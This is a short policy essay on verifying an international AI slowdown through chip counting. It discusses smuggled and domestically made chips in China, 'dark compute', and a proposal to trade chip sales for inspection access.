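If companies only had to limit the share of their compute that goes to capabilities, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, but the total number wouldn't matter much. To rule out secret projects, though, inspectors would need an extremely accurate count. At the end of 2025, China had AI chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s. If it hid 1% of that capacity, equivalent to 20,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months with the chips running at 40% of their full speed.

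Export controls make it harder for inspectors to count chips, because smugglers try to make theirs untraceable. The uncertainty range in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide. Inspectors would start an agreement with that gap in their records, and Chinese companies would have to admit to owning banned chips to close it. If the same chips had been imported legally, with a registry and location checks, inspectors would know where to begin. Chips made in China are also hard to count, because only the Chinese government can give inspectors access to the factories' records. If controls speed up Chinese production, they add to the number of chips that outsiders can't check for themselves.

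Scarcity can still help a joint slowdown, because a country with few chips can hide fewer and takes longer to catch up if it breaks the agreement. Large sales to China would make its chips easier to count, but would also give it more computing power to use if the agreement collapsed. AI Futures Project wants governments to start limiting "dark compute", its term for chips outside any monitoring, now. It also warns that without preparation, the only reliable way to enforce a sudden international halt might be for each country to switch off most of its AI chips.

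Verification needs chips that inspectors can count. Keeping chips scarce is a separate advantage that partly conflicts with verification. A government that wanted both could keep its controls but offer to sell chips to any country that registered them, let inspectors see how it used them, and opened its own chip factories to the same checks. China would then have something to gain from being inspected. The offer would reduce the United States' lead somewhat, and it would be a mistake if the inspections didn't work. Many of the tools the inspections would need, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips, are still years from use.
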